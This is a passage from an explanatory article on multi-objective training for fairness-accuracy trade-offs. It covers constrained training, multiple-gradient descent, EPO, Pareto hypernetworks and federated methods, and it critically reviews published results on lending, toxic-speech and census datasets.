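Any two models can be mixed this way, and for every point on the straight line between them, some mixture does at least as well. The front of error against the parity gap is therefore convex once randomised classifiers are allowed, and the same argument covers the equal opportunity gap. Linear scalarization finds the models at the ends of each straight stretch, and mixing them gives the points in between. Linear scalarization's failure to find B matters only if the bank insists on a single deterministic model.

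A bank might well insist on one. As with different settings in different branches, identical applicants could get different answers, and a refused applicant might succeed by applying again. Chance decides the outcome for every applicant on whom A and C disagree. Exactly one of the two is wrong in each such case, so with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, they must disagree on between 10 and 30 per cent of applicants.

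The bank could fix the draw for each person, for example by computing it from an identity number. Applicants could then no longer get a new draw by reapplying, but the outcome would still be arbitrary. The draw must also be unrelated to group membership, or the calculation of the gap no longer holds. The bank has to maintain and audit two models, and the promised gap is an average, so the gap in a small batch of decisions may differ from it.

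### A limit on the gap

A regulator is more likely to set a maximum gap than a weight. Constrained training uses the limit directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{error}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_{\text{gap}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

With a limit of 0.15, the bank can't use A, and B has less error than C, so the rule selects B. Any limit from 0.14 up to just under 0.20 also selects B. A constraint can therefore find models that linear scalarization misses. Like Chebyshev scalarization, it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, because two models with the same error may both meet the limit.

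In practice, many algorithms handle the constraint by adding a penalty $\mu(\ell_{\text{gap}} - \varepsilon)$ to the error. They raise $\mu$ while the model's gap is above the limit $\varepsilon$ and lower it while the gap is below. At each fixed $\mu$ this is linear scalarization again, so it can't select B. Below $\mu = 0.56$ the best model is A, whose gap is above the limit, and above $\mu = 0.56$ it is C, whose gap is below the limit, so the algorithm alternates between the two. This does no harm if the algorithm returns a random mixture of the models it found along the way. For a limit of 0.14, using A two-thirds of the time and C one-third gives an error of 0.133, compared with 0.16 for B.

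Agarwal and colleagues proposed a well-known method of this type in 2018. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning*, object that it must solve a new classification problem at every step. Turning its randomised classifier into a deterministic one requires a grid search, which they say takes a prohibitive amount of computation when there are more than two groups. They also argue that constrained training in general may return a dominated model. An exact solution can be dominated only in the weak sense above, so this objection mainly concerns methods that simplify the constraint or stop before reaching the optimum, both of which are common with neural networks. The limit also applies only to the surrogate, so the true gap may still exceed it.

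### Steps that improve both losses

Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, recalculates the weights at every step so that neither loss gets worse. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the error loss and $g_2$ the gradient of the gap loss. The algorithm finds the shortest vector among all their weighted averages and moves the network in the opposite direction:

$$d = \alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2, \quad \text{with } \alpha \in [0,1] \text{ chosen to minimise } \lVert d \rVert^2$$

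Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its error loss and gap loss are $g_1 = (5, 1)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Averaging them with equal weights gives (2, 1). A small step in the opposite direction lowers the error loss but raises the gap loss, because the dot product of (2, 1) and $g_2$ is negative. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0, 1), with weights of 1/6 and 5/6. A small step opposite to (0, 1) lowers both losses at the same rate.

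This always works because $d$ is the point closest to the origin in a convex set, which implies that $d \cdot g_i \ge \lVert d \rVert^2$ for both gradients. As long as $d$ isn't zero, a small enough step improves both losses. When $d$ is zero, the model is Pareto stationary and the algorithm stops. Finding $d$ takes little compute even for a large network, because the calculation uses only the dot products of the gradients and solves for one weight per loss.

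However, the user can't choose where the algorithm stops. Since neither loss can rise, a network that starts at (0.18, 0.16) could reach B but never C, whose error is 0.20. Ten runs on the artificial problem from *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* all ended near the middle of the front.

In 2022, Liu and Vicente applied this algorithm to fairness, using a version that estimates gradients from random samples of the data. According to *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Liu and Vicente treated fairness as a second objective alongside accuracy and measured it by the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the prediction.

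### Dividing the front into regions

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* adds preferences by dividing the space of losses into wedges. The developer picks several directions from the origin, and each wedge contains the loss pairs closest in angle to one of them. With five directions at 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, C is in the 0-degree wedge, B is in the 45-degree wedge and A is in the 67.5-degree wedge.

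The method trains one network per wedge in two phases. Write $u_k$ for the chosen direction, $u_j$ for any other direction and $\ell$ for the pair of losses. The network is inside its wedge when

$$(u_j - u_k) \cdot \ell \le 0 \quad \text{for every } j$$

Phase one takes steps that reduce the violations of the conditions, without trying to lower the losses, until the network enters its wedge. Phase two uses multiple-gradient descent, with an extra gradient for each condition the network is close to violating. With two losses and five such conditions, each step solves for only seven gradient weights, however many parameters the network has.

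Ten runs on the artificial problem produced solutions spread along the whole front. Without phase one, the method missed the ends. But *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2021) notes that the network is not guaranteed to stay in its wedge during phase two. Even if it does, the user gets a model somewhere in the wedge, and the number of directions needed to narrow the wedges grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

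### Exact Pareto Optimal search

Mahapatra and Rajan's own method, EPO, aims for a precise point. It uses the user's preference vector $r$ to define a ray with direction $t = (1/r_1, 1/r_2, \dots)$, then searches for a Pareto optimal model on that ray. EPO may let some losses rise temporarily during the search.

Each update has three steps:

1. Choose the desired change in the losses. If they are off the ray, the anchor $a$ is the part of the loss vector at right angles to it. If they are on the ray or very near it, the anchor is the loss vector itself.

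$$a = \ell - \frac{\ell \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t \quad \text{(off the ray)}, \qquad a = \ell \quad \text{(on the ray)}$$

2. Find the combination of gradients that comes closest to producing that change. Here $J$ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the losses.

$$\beta^* = \arg\min_{\beta \in [-1,1]^m} \lVert J J^{\top} \beta - a \rVert^2$$

3. Update the network with step size $\eta$.

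$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_j \beta^*_j \nabla \ell_j$$

A small update changes the losses by about $-\eta a$, so a loss falls if its entry in $a$ is positive and rises if it is negative. The coefficients $\beta$ can be negative, which multiple-gradient descent doesn't allow, so EPO can increase one loss to reach the ray.

Suppose the user requests (2/3, 1/3), which fits model A, and training starts at losses of (0.30, 0.15). Multiple-gradient descent cannot reach A from there, because the gap loss would have to rise from 0.15 to 0.20. The nearest point on the ray is (0.12, 0.24), so the anchor is (0.18, −0.09). With the gradients (5, 1) and (−1, 1) from before, the solution is $\beta = (0, -0.045)$, which raises the gap loss and lowers the error loss twice as fast. Once the losses reach the ray, EPO switches anchors and lowers both in proportion until they reach A at (0.10, 0.20).

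Along this path, the larger of the two weighted losses falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and then to 0.067. Mahapatra and Rajan prove that this maximum never rises if the steps are small enough and the gradients meet a regularity condition. The maximum is the Chebyshev objective with both $z$ values set to zero, so EPO can be seen as a more careful way to descend that objective.

The original version of EPO, from 2020, used a different anchor. It took each weighted loss's share of the total, $s_j = r_j\ell_j / \sum_k r_k\ell_k$, and measured imbalance among the $m$ losses as

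$$\mu = \sum_j s_j \log(m s_j), \qquad a_j = r_j\,\bigl(\log(m s_j) - \mu\bigr)$$

The uniformity score described earlier is $1 - \mu$. This anchor also leads to the ray, but by a curved and longer path.

Mahapatra and Rajan tested EPO on images that combine two small pictures, with one loss for classifying each picture. For all five preference vectors on three datasets, EPO was more accurate on both tasks than *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, and its solutions were closer to the requested ray. Linear scalarization did worst. They explain that opposing gradients partly cancel under fixed weights, which makes the updates smaller. Every method used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, so linear scalarization might have done better with its own learning rate.

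*PMGDA* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2024) has the same goal and uses a separate function to measure how far a model is from the user's preference. Training reduces this function along with the losses, and the preference does not have to be a ray.

### Requests that miss the front

Asking for an exact ratio can lead to a bad model. A user who cares mostly about error might enter (0.9, 0.1). Linear scalarization with these weights selects A. Treated as a ray, the same numbers specify a gap loss nine times the error loss, and no Pareto optimal model among the three comes close. When the ray misses the front, EPO moves toward the point where the ray meets the boundary of the attainable losses. That point may be a dominated model, less fair than A and no more accurate.

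Evenly spaced rays can also produce badly spaced models. Chen and Kwok (2022), in *Multi-Objective Deep Learning with Adaptive Reference Vectors*, give an example where evenly spaced rays all lead to models near the two ends of the front. Their method adjusts the rays along with the network during training, either to spread the models far apart or to give them a large hypervolume. These goals conflict somewhat, since the sets of models with the largest hypervolume on their artificial test problems were not evenly spread.

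### Tracing the front from a known point

Once a developer has one Pareto optimal model, nearby ones should take less work than starting again. Such a model is Pareto stationary, with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and any small step changes the losses so that

$$\alpha_1 \Delta\ell_1 + \alpha_2 \Delta\ell_2 \approx 0$$

On the Pareto front, one loss can fall only if the other rises, so the step runs along the front. Multiple-gradient descent stops there, but a version of EPO keeps moving towards the requested ray. It uses an anchor at right angles to the loss vector. This anchor always has some component along the front unless the model is already on the ray. Because the front curves and the steps are straight, this version alternates between moving along the front and lowering both losses to return to it. Each model it produces along the way is another approximate trade-off.

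Kamani and colleagues designed a tracing method for fairness. They first find one model on the front, then extend the method to reach others according to the user's preference. For equal opportunity, they compute each group's average loss on truly positive cases. For every pair of groups, they add an objective that penalises the difference between these losses. Counting the overall loss, two groups give two objectives and five groups give eleven. They prove that the method converges to Pareto stationary models. But equal average losses don't guarantee equal approval rates, so a model can do well on these objectives and still have an equal opportunity gap.

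### A test on text classification

Du and colleagues compared most of these rules on fairness in two language tasks. In the first, the classifier had to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset while keeping error rates similar across racial groups. In the second, it had to identify which of five medical occupations a short biography from the BiasBios dataset describes, while keeping error rates similar for men and women. The classifier was a pretrained text encoder with two layers added on top.

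Controllable Pareto Trade-off (CPT) is a variant of multiple-gradient descent in which the user requests a ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss. While the current ratio is far from the requested one, CPT lowers only the loss that is too large. Once the ratio is close, it lowers both, along with a third loss that measures the remaining mismatch. CPT also averages the gradients over recent steps, because a small random batch of data may contain nobody from some groups, and ignores the gradients of parameters close to zero, because those gradients may be mostly noise.

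They trained each method for six requested ratios with four random seeds and measured hypervolume on test data:

| Method | Jigsaw | BiasBios |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarization | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| EPO | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| CPT | 0.73 | 0.54 |

CPT leads EPO by only 0.01 on each dataset, but its advantage in control is clearer. The table below gives accuracy and an unfairness score, which adds up how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates. Lower scores are fairer.

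| Requested ratio, fairness loss to classification loss | Jigsaw accuracy | Jigsaw unfairness | BiasBios accuracy | BiasBios unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 73.2% | 7.86 | 88.0% | 7.85 |
| 1 to 1 | 72.1% | 3.47 | 85.3% | 7.84 |
| 1 to 3 | 69.8% | 2.55 | 75.8% | 4.25 |

With EPO on Jigsaw, the request for a balance between fairness and accuracy produced the least fair of the six models. With linear scalarization, the order of the models mostly matched the order of the requests, but the fairest setting on Jigsaw had an accuracy of 50.8 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

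On BiasBios, however, CPT's models do poorly on the measures that affect users. For the balanced request, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* reached 90.2 per cent accuracy with an unfairness score of 6.94. That model dominates five of CPT's six, although its lead in unfairness over one of them is only 0.01. CPT still has the higher hypervolume because Du and colleagues computed it from the losses. A user who wanted a biography classifier would do better with the older method unless they accepted a loss of about 14 points of accuracy to use CPT's fairest model.

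### A front between groups

*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) instead treats each group's loss as a separate objective, so a model is dominated if another predicts at least as well for every group and better for at least one. Fairness penalties can produce dominated models. For example, a penalty might equalise two groups' losses of 0.10 and 0.20 by raising both to 0.22. When Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression models on census employment data with increasingly strong penalties, the models moved well away from the Pareto front for men's and women's losses.

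Those penalised models can still be Pareto optimal when the two objectives are error and unfairness, because a model with a lower loss for every group, and so a lower overall loss, may be less fair. Whether a penalised model is wasteful therefore depends on whether closing the gap between groups is worth making everyone's predictions worse.

Tanji and colleagues rule out such sacrifices. Their method, BADR, searches the front between groups for the model with the lowest value of a chosen fairness measure. It solves two nested problems:

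$$\min_{\lambda}\ \text{Unfairness}(\theta_\lambda) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta \sum_a \lambda_a F_a(\theta)$$

Here $F_a$ is the average loss of group $a$, and the weights $\lambda_a$ are non-negative and sum to one. The inner problem is linear scalarization over groups, which keeps the model on the front. The outer problem adjusts the weights to make the model fairer.

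Solving the inner problem again after every change of weights would be slow, so BADR updates the model, an auxiliary vector $v$ and the weights together. At each step it moves the model a little towards lower weighted loss. It then updates $v$, which estimates how the trained model's unfairness would change with the groups' weights. If the product of $v$ and group $a$'s gradient is positive, more weight on that group would make the model less fair, so BADR lowers the weight.

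On 102 census datasets split by sex, BADR had an average test accuracy of 76.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for training with equal group weights. Its average unfairness was 0.295, compared with 0.343 for equal weights and 0.337 for a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group. These unfairness scores measure individual fairness, which means similar people receive similar predictions, so they don't show how much BADR would reduce a demographic parity gap. In a separate regression test that used demographic parity, average unfairness was 1.10 with equal weights and 0.87 with BADR, though BADR's prediction error was slightly higher.

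BADR doesn't let users choose how much accuracy to give up, because it returns one model for each fairness measure. Its convergence proofs require strongly convex losses, which regularised logistic regression has and neural networks generally don't. Even for logistic regression, unfairness along the front often had several local minima, so the search may stop before it finds the fairest model.

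## How can a hypernetwork produce a model for any preference?

The training rules described so far produce one model at a time, so a bank that wants a different compromise has to train again. A hypernetwork avoids this by learning how a classifier's weights should change with the preference. Navon and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 and named the task Pareto front learning. The task is to train a single system that returns a suitable model for any preference vector, including vectors not chosen before training. They called their system a Pareto hypernetwork.

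### The training loop

A Pareto hypernetwork involves two networks. The target network is the classifier that makes the decisions. The hypernetwork takes the preference vector $r$ as input and outputs all the target network's weights $\theta$. If $h$ is the hypernetwork and $\phi$ stands for its own weights, then

$$\theta = h(r;\phi)$$

Training adjusts only $\phi$. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a preference vector $r$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one.
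2. Feed $r$ to the hypernetwork to get the target network's weights.
3. Run the target network on a small batch of data and compute every loss.
4. Trace the losses back through the target network into the hypernetwork, and adjust $\phi$ to lower them in the proportions that $r$ calls for.

The Dirichlet distribution has a parameter that controls how extreme the sampled preference vectors are. At 1, every vector is equally likely. Navon and colleagues used 0.2, which makes vectors with most of their weight on one objective more likely.

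A small example shows how the loop works. Suppose the target network has a single parameter $\theta$, the first loss is $\theta^2$, and the second is $(1-\theta)^2$. If a user puts weight $r_2$ on the second loss and $1 - r_2$ on the first, the weighted sum is lowest at $\theta = r_2$, so an ideal hypernetwork would return $r_2$. Suppose the hypernetwork is a straight line, $\theta = a + b\,r_2$. It starts with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, so at first every user gets the same model.

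Say the first draw is $r_2 = 0.2$. The weighted loss has slope 0.6 at $\theta = 0.5$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the update lowers $a$ to 0.44 and $b$ to −0.012. If the next draw is $r_2 = 0.8$, the hypernetwork returns 0.43, the slope is −0.74, and the update raises $a$ to 0.51 and $b$ to 0.047. The two users now get slightly different models, and the user with the larger $r_2$ correctly gets the larger $\theta$. After many draws the line approaches $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which is correct for every preference, including those that were never drawn in training.

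### Fixed weights or a ray

Navon and colleagues' linear and EPO versions differ only in the last part of the loop. The linear version uses the preference numbers themselves as weights on the losses, while the other recalculates the weights at every step with EPO, to steer the model towards the requested ray:

$$\text{linear: } \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \sum_i r_i \nabla_\phi \ell_i \qquad\qquad \text{EPO: } \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \sum_i \beta_i \nabla_\phi \ell_i$$

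Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ holds the EPO coefficients, which depend on the current losses.

The linear version is simple and fast, but it has the same weakness as linear scalarization on fronts that bulge away from the origin. The EPO version covered the whole front on three artificial problems with such fronts. On one of them, it reached the front for some rays where separate EPO runs failed.

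The EPO version is slower because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Its behaviour is also harder to analyse because there is no single quantity that training lowers. EPO picks a good step for one model, but changing $\phi$ also changes the models for all the other preferences. This can help, since what is learned for one preference carries over to nearby ones, but it can also move a model away from its own best weights.

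### Does the right model change smoothly?

Ordinary neural networks are good at learning smooth functions. A hypernetwork therefore has a better chance of success if a small change in the preference calls for only a small change in the weights. Navon and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear scalarization. Suppose that at preference $\hat r$ a model $\hat\theta$ is stationary,

$$\sum_i \hat r_i \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0,$$

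and that the Hessian of the weighted loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, has full rank there. Then for all preferences close enough to $\hat r$ there is a smooth function $\theta(r)$ whose models are also stationary. The proof uses the implicit function theorem. In the one-weight example, the second derivative of the weighted loss is always 2, and the smooth function is $\theta = r_2$.

Full rank means that the gradient changes whichever way one moves the weights. If some direction is flat, a whole line of models is equally good, and the theorem no longer gives a unique one to follow. Neural networks usually have flat directions. In a common design, a unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every decision unchanged. So the assumption fails for many networks that people train. A smooth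 function may still exist for them, but this proof doesn't show that one does.

The result is also local. With the three models from earlier, the best choice under linear scalarization jumps from C to A when the weight on error passes about 0.64. A hypernetwork's output changes continuously with the preference, so it can't jump from C to A without passing through other parameter settings, some of which may give dominated classifiers.

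### The fairness experiment

Navon and colleagues tested the method on three objectives: the classification loss, a loss for the difference between groups in false positive rates, and a loss for the difference in false negative rates. The last targets the equal opportunity gap, because a group's false negative rate is one minus its true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases classified as positive. The datasets were Adult, Default and Bank, which records whether customers accepted a bank's telephone offer.

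For comparison, each of three rules was used to train ten separate networks, one per preference vector. The target network was small, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. Hypervolume was computed from the three losses on test data, with reference point (1, 1, 1). Training times are for the Adult dataset.

| Method | Adult hypervolume | Adult uniformity | Default hypervolume | Default uniformity | Bank hypervolume | Bank uniformity | Minutes |
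|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, linear | 0.628 | 0.109 | 0.522 | 0.069 | 0.704 | 0.215 | 9.0 |
| Separate, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* | 0.614 | 0.458 | 0.548 | 0.471 | 0.638 | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Separate, EPO | 0.608 | 0.734 | 0.537 | 0.533 | 0.713 | 0.881 | 15.5 |
| Hypernetwork, linear | 0.658 | 0.289 | 0.551 | 0.108 | 0.730 | 0.615 | 1.1 |
| Hypernetwork, EPO | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.548 | 0.359 | 0.748 | 0.821 | 1.8 |

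The hypernetwork saves a lot of time. One separate linear network takes 0.9 minutes and the linear hypernetwork takes only a little longer, so the hypernetwork is faster as soon as a bank wants two models.

The advantage in hypervolume is less secure, because the comparison was uneven in two ways. As described earlier, the hypernetworks had 150 preference vectors with which to fill the space, and the separate networks had ten. At the same ten vectors, the hypervolumes were:

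| | Adult | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate networks | 0.628 | 0.548 | 0.713 |
| Hypernetwork, linear | 0.624 | 0.538 | 0.695 |
| Hypernetwork, EPO | 0.631 | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The EPO hypernetwork leads by 0.003 on Adult and 0.004 on Bank, and both hypernetworks trail on Default. Navon and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary across repeated runs, so the small leads may be due to chance.

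Navon and colleagues also tuned the hypernetworks and the separate networks differently. For the hypernetworks, they chose the learning rate and other settings that gave the highest hypervolume on validation data, the same score they then used to compare methods. For the separate networks, they tuned on a single preference vector, discarded the dominated models, and applied the settings with the highest uniformity to all ten vectors. They did this to save computation, since tuning by hypervolume means training all ten networks again for every candidate setting. But with three candidate learning rates, that would have taken only about 27 minutes for the linear networks on Adult. Uniformity is also an odd criterion for linear scalarization, which doesn't aim for a ray.

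One hypernetwork seems to have roughly matched ten separate networks on these small datasets, in about an eighth of the time. Whether users get the ratio they ask for depends on the dataset. At the same ten vectors, the EPO hypernetwork's uniformity was 0.742 on Adult, slightly above that of the separate EPO networks, but only 0.395 on Default, where the separate networks scored 0.533.

In another test, on robot-arm data with seven losses, the hypernetwork performed almost as well on preferences it had not seen in training. Navon and colleagues trained it on preferences from a fixed grid, then evaluated it on a second grid shifted as far as possible from the first. Hypervolume fell from 0.7337 to 0.7336 and uniformity from 0.163 to 0.158. Uniformity was poor on both grids, however, so users would rarely have received the ratio they requested.

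### The cost of generating every weight

A plain hypernetwork is much larger than the network it generates. For each target weight, its last layer needs one weight per unit in the layer before. In the fairness experiment that earlier layer had 25 units, so the 800 weights between the target's two hidden layers required 20,000 weights in the hypernetwork. This is not a problem for a small classifier, but ResNet18, a standard image network, has about 11.4 million weights, so a hypernetwork with 100 units in that earlier layer would need more than 1.1 billion.

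Chunking reduces the cost by generating the target's weights in pieces with the same output layer. The hypernetwork receives the preference and a short list of numbers $c$ that identifies the piece. Training learns these lists along with everything else. The weights of a piece are

$$\theta_{c} = A\,h(r, c; \phi)$$

where $A$ is a matrix that many pieces share. If we divide ResNet18 into 1,000 pieces of 11,400 weights and keep 100 units, $A$ has 1.14 million entries. The price is flexibility. Each piece is a combination of the same 100 columns of $A$, so the hypernetwork can no longer reach every possible set of weights.

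This restriction barely reduced performance on image classification. Navon and colleagues' hypernetwork reached a similar or better hypervolume with about one-fiftieth as many weights as five separate ResNet18 networks, which have 57 million in total. Chunking reduces the number of weights to train and store, but the generated network still has 11.4 million weights and takes as long to run as any other ResNet18. Later fairness systems have instead generated only some of the target's weights and shared the rest across preferences.

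### Training a whole set of models at once

A Pareto hypernetwork considers one preference per step, so nothing in its training rewards models for covering different parts of the front. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks*, proposed a version called PHN-HVI that generates several models at each step, 16 in their two-objective experiments, and improves them as a set. Training maximises

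$$\text{HV}(\ell^1, \dots, \ell^p) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{p} \cos(r^i, \ell^i)$$

where HV is the hypervolume of the $p$ models, $\ell^i$ is the list of losses of model $i$, and $r^i$ is its preference vector. The cosine is largest when the losses point in the same direction as the preference vector. Without this term, training could produce a good set of models with no connection between a user's request and the model returned.

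The hypervolume term weights the losses differently for each model, depending on where the other models are. In the earlier example of A, B and C, with reference point (0.5, 0.5), a tiny reduction in A's error increases the dominated area by 0.30 times that reduction, while a tiny reduction in its gap increases the area by only 0.06 times. For C, the factors are 0.12 for error and 0.30 for the gap. Training therefore pushes A mainly towards lower error and C mainly towards a smaller gap. It pushes B, which lies between them, only weakly, because B's factors are 0.06 for error and 0.04 for the gap.

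With two objectives, Hoang and colleagues also divide the range of preferences into equal slices and draw one preference from each, so that the models start well spread. With more objectives, the number of slices grows too fast for this to be practical, so they go back to the Dirichlet distribution.

They compared PHN-HVI with both of Navon and colleagues' hypernetworks and with COSMOS, which feeds the preference into an ordinary network. All methods used the same test preferences. PHN-HVI had the highest hypervolume on all six datasets, three of which appear here:

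| Dataset | Hypernetwork, linear | Hypernetwork, EPO | COSMOS | PHN-HVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of clothing images | 2.219 | 2.238 | 2.324 | 2.408 |
| Drug reviews | 1.208 | 1.226 | did not converge | 1.294 |
| Robot arm | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.830 | 0.949 |

PHN-HVI can be expected to have some advantage because it trains directly on the score used to compare the methods. None of the six datasets concerns fairness, so the method's value for the bank's problem is untested here.

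Hoang and colleagues acknowledge a limit that their method shares with the linear hypernetwork. If the front is in separate pieces, a system whose output changes smoothly has to cross the gaps between them, and the models it returns there are dominated. They suggest removing those models afterwards. On an artificial problem with such a front, the EPO hypernetwork avoided dominated models but found only part of the front.

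### Equal accuracy in toxic-speech filters

Gupta and colleagues brought hypernetworks to a larger language model in their 2025 study of filters for toxic posts. Their notion of fairness is accuracy parity: the filter should be right equally often for two demographic groups. To train for it, they built a surrogate loss called Group Accuracy Parity (GAP):

$$\text{GAP} = \left(\text{WCE}_{1} - \text{WCE}_{2}\right)^2$$

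$\text{WCE}_g$ is the cross-entropy for group $g$, with extra weight on whichever label, toxic or harmless, is rarer.

They used two datasets. The first contained 24,783 tweets, grouped by whether an automatic dialect classifier labeled the author's writing as African American English or Standard American English. The second contained online comments, grouped by whether they targeted men or women. The filter was BERT, a pretrained language model, with every layer frozen except the final classification layer.

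BERT trained only for accuracy classified 88.8 per cent of tweets correctly, and its accuracy differed by 5.9 points between the two groups of authors. Gupta and colleagues then added fairness penalties. GAP gave the same overall accuracy as an earlier loss that equalises false negative rates, and its accuracy difference between groups was 0.9 points smaller on the tweets and 1.5 points smaller on the comments. The comparison favoured GAP because the earlier loss was designed to reduce a different gap.

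To cover the whole range of trade-offs, they used SUHNPF, a hypernetwork with a different design from Navon and colleagues'. It tests candidate models for stationarity and learns to identify which trade-offs are on the front. GAP left a smaller accuracy difference than the two rival losses at every setting they tried. Training BERT separately for five trade-offs would take about 500 minutes. The hypernetwork needed about 160 minutes of training and another 20 to extract each model, or 260 for five, so it saves time only from the third trade-off onwards. Staff couldn't change the trade-off instantly, because extracting a new model takes 20 minutes.

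GAP does not correspond one-to-one with the accuracy difference, although Gupta and colleagues state that it does. Suppose two groups are alike except for four toxic posts in each. The filter gives all four posts in group 1 a toxicity score of 0.6 and catches them all. In group 2 it gives three posts 0.9 and one post 0.18, so it misses one. The average cross-entropy is 0.51 in both groups, so GAP is zero even though the filter is less accurate on group 2. Like other surrogates, GAP is useful but doesn't always match the quantity it stands in for.

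Accuracy parity is a doubtful goal for these tweets. Annotators had marked 96 per cent of the tweets in African American English as toxic, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the labels may be biased. A filter that flagged all of these tweets would be 96 per cent accurate on them, far better than BERT, even though it would flag every harmless one.

The false positive rate measures that harm better. When Kovatchev and colleagues moved the preference from accuracy alone to fairness alone in the 2022 version of the study, BERT's accuracy difference fell from 6.1 points to 0.1, and its overall accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.5 per cent. On test data, the false positive rate fell from 13.3 to 8.8 per cent for African American English and rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for Standard American English. The improvement for African American English amounts to only about three tweets, because the test set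 had about 60 of the dataset's 302 harmless tweets in that dialect.

Kovatchev and colleagues also compared SUHNPF with Navon and colleagues' hypernetwork, and the two produced visibly different fronts for the same classifiers. They attribute the difference to EPO, whose optimality test they consider valid only for convex losses. This explanation is questionable, because SUHNPF's stationarity test doesn't guarantee optimality for neural networks either.

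### Clients with different data

In federated learning, users differ in their data as well as their preferences. Several clients, such as banks, train a model jointly without showing one another their records. Each bank trains the model on its own customers' records and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. One bank may be able to achieve a trade-off that another cannot, because their applicants differ.

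In this field, "fairness" can mean fairness between clients, where the model works about equally well for every bank, or fairness between demographic groups, which is the subject here. A model with 85 per cent accuracy at every bank is perfectly fair between clients, even if all the banks approve group 1 far more often than group 2. PraFFL and HetPFL, the two hypernetwork systems described below, measure fairness between demographic groups by differences in the rate of positive decisions.

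Ye and Tang (2024), in *PraFFL*, split each bank's classifier in two. The first part turns an applicant's details into a list of features, and all banks share it. The second part turns those features into a decision, and a hypernetwork at each bank generates it from the preference vector. Each round of training has three stages:

1. Every participating bank improves its copy of the shared part, using only the classification loss, with the preference fixed at (1/2, 1/2).
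2. It freezes the shared part and trains its own hypernetwork on randomly drawn preferences.
3. It sends the shared part to the server for averaging, and keeps the hypernetwork.

Since the hypernetworks never leave the banks, neither the server nor a competitor learns how much a bank cares about fairness.

The hypernetwork minimises a form of Chebyshev scalarization that divides by the preference numbers:

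$$\max\left\{\frac{\ell_{\text{error}}}{\lambda_{\text{error}}},\ \frac{\ell_{\text{gap}}}{\lambda_{\text{gap}}}\right\}$$

(The 2024 version first subtracts the best value of each loss.) Dividing reverses the usual meaning of a preference vector. A bank that wants a small gap has to enter a small number for it, because the number represents how much of that loss the bank will tolerate.

Ye and Tang prove that if the shared part of the classifier is fixed, every Pareto optimal choice of the second part has a preference vector that selects it. The result concerns the exact minimum, which training may not reach. The design also restricts the possible classifiers, because the shared features serve only accuracy and only the second part can correct for unfairness.

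They compared PraFFL, evaluated at 1,001 preferences, with five federated methods that each returned one model. PraFFL had the highest hypervolume on all four datasets. On Adult it scored 1.010, and the best rival, Agnosticfair, scored 0.947. The individual models are less impressive. These are averages over three runs on Adult:

| Model | Error rate | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agnosticfair | 0.150 | 0.103 |
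| FedFB | 0.242 | 0.000 |
| PraFFL, most accurate | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| PraFFL, fairest | 0.285 | 0.013 |

FedFB's single model dominates PraFFL's fairest model, and Agnosticfair makes fewer errors than PraFFL's most accurate model with almost the same gap. PraFFL scores higher because it also offers many compromises between these two extremes. The other methods had no models there because nobody had trained them for other settings.

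PraFFL also took longer to train, needing 4,593 minutes for the three runs on Adult, compared with 1,080 for FedFB. A bank that wanted four trade-offs or fewer could retrain FedFB for each one in less time. On a small artificial dataset, the break-even point was 18 trade-offs. PraFFL's training time is long, but it stays constant however many preferences a client has, while other methods' times grow in proportion. Ye, Kou and Tang emphasise this in a 2025 revision of *PraFFL*.

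The revised version also changes the fairness measure. The new measure is the largest difference between any group's rate of positive decisions and the overall rate, which allows for more than two groups. The bank in the first example approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another of equal size, so its gap is now 0.10 instead of 0.20. Gaps from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

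### Local and global fronts

In PraFFL, each bank learns a local front, the best compromises between fairness and accuracy on its own customers. A regulator may care more about the global front, the best compromises on all the banks' customers together. A hypernetwork that suits one bank can do badly on other banks' applicants. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Ye and Tang, 2025) introduces HetPFL, which is designed to learn both fronts.

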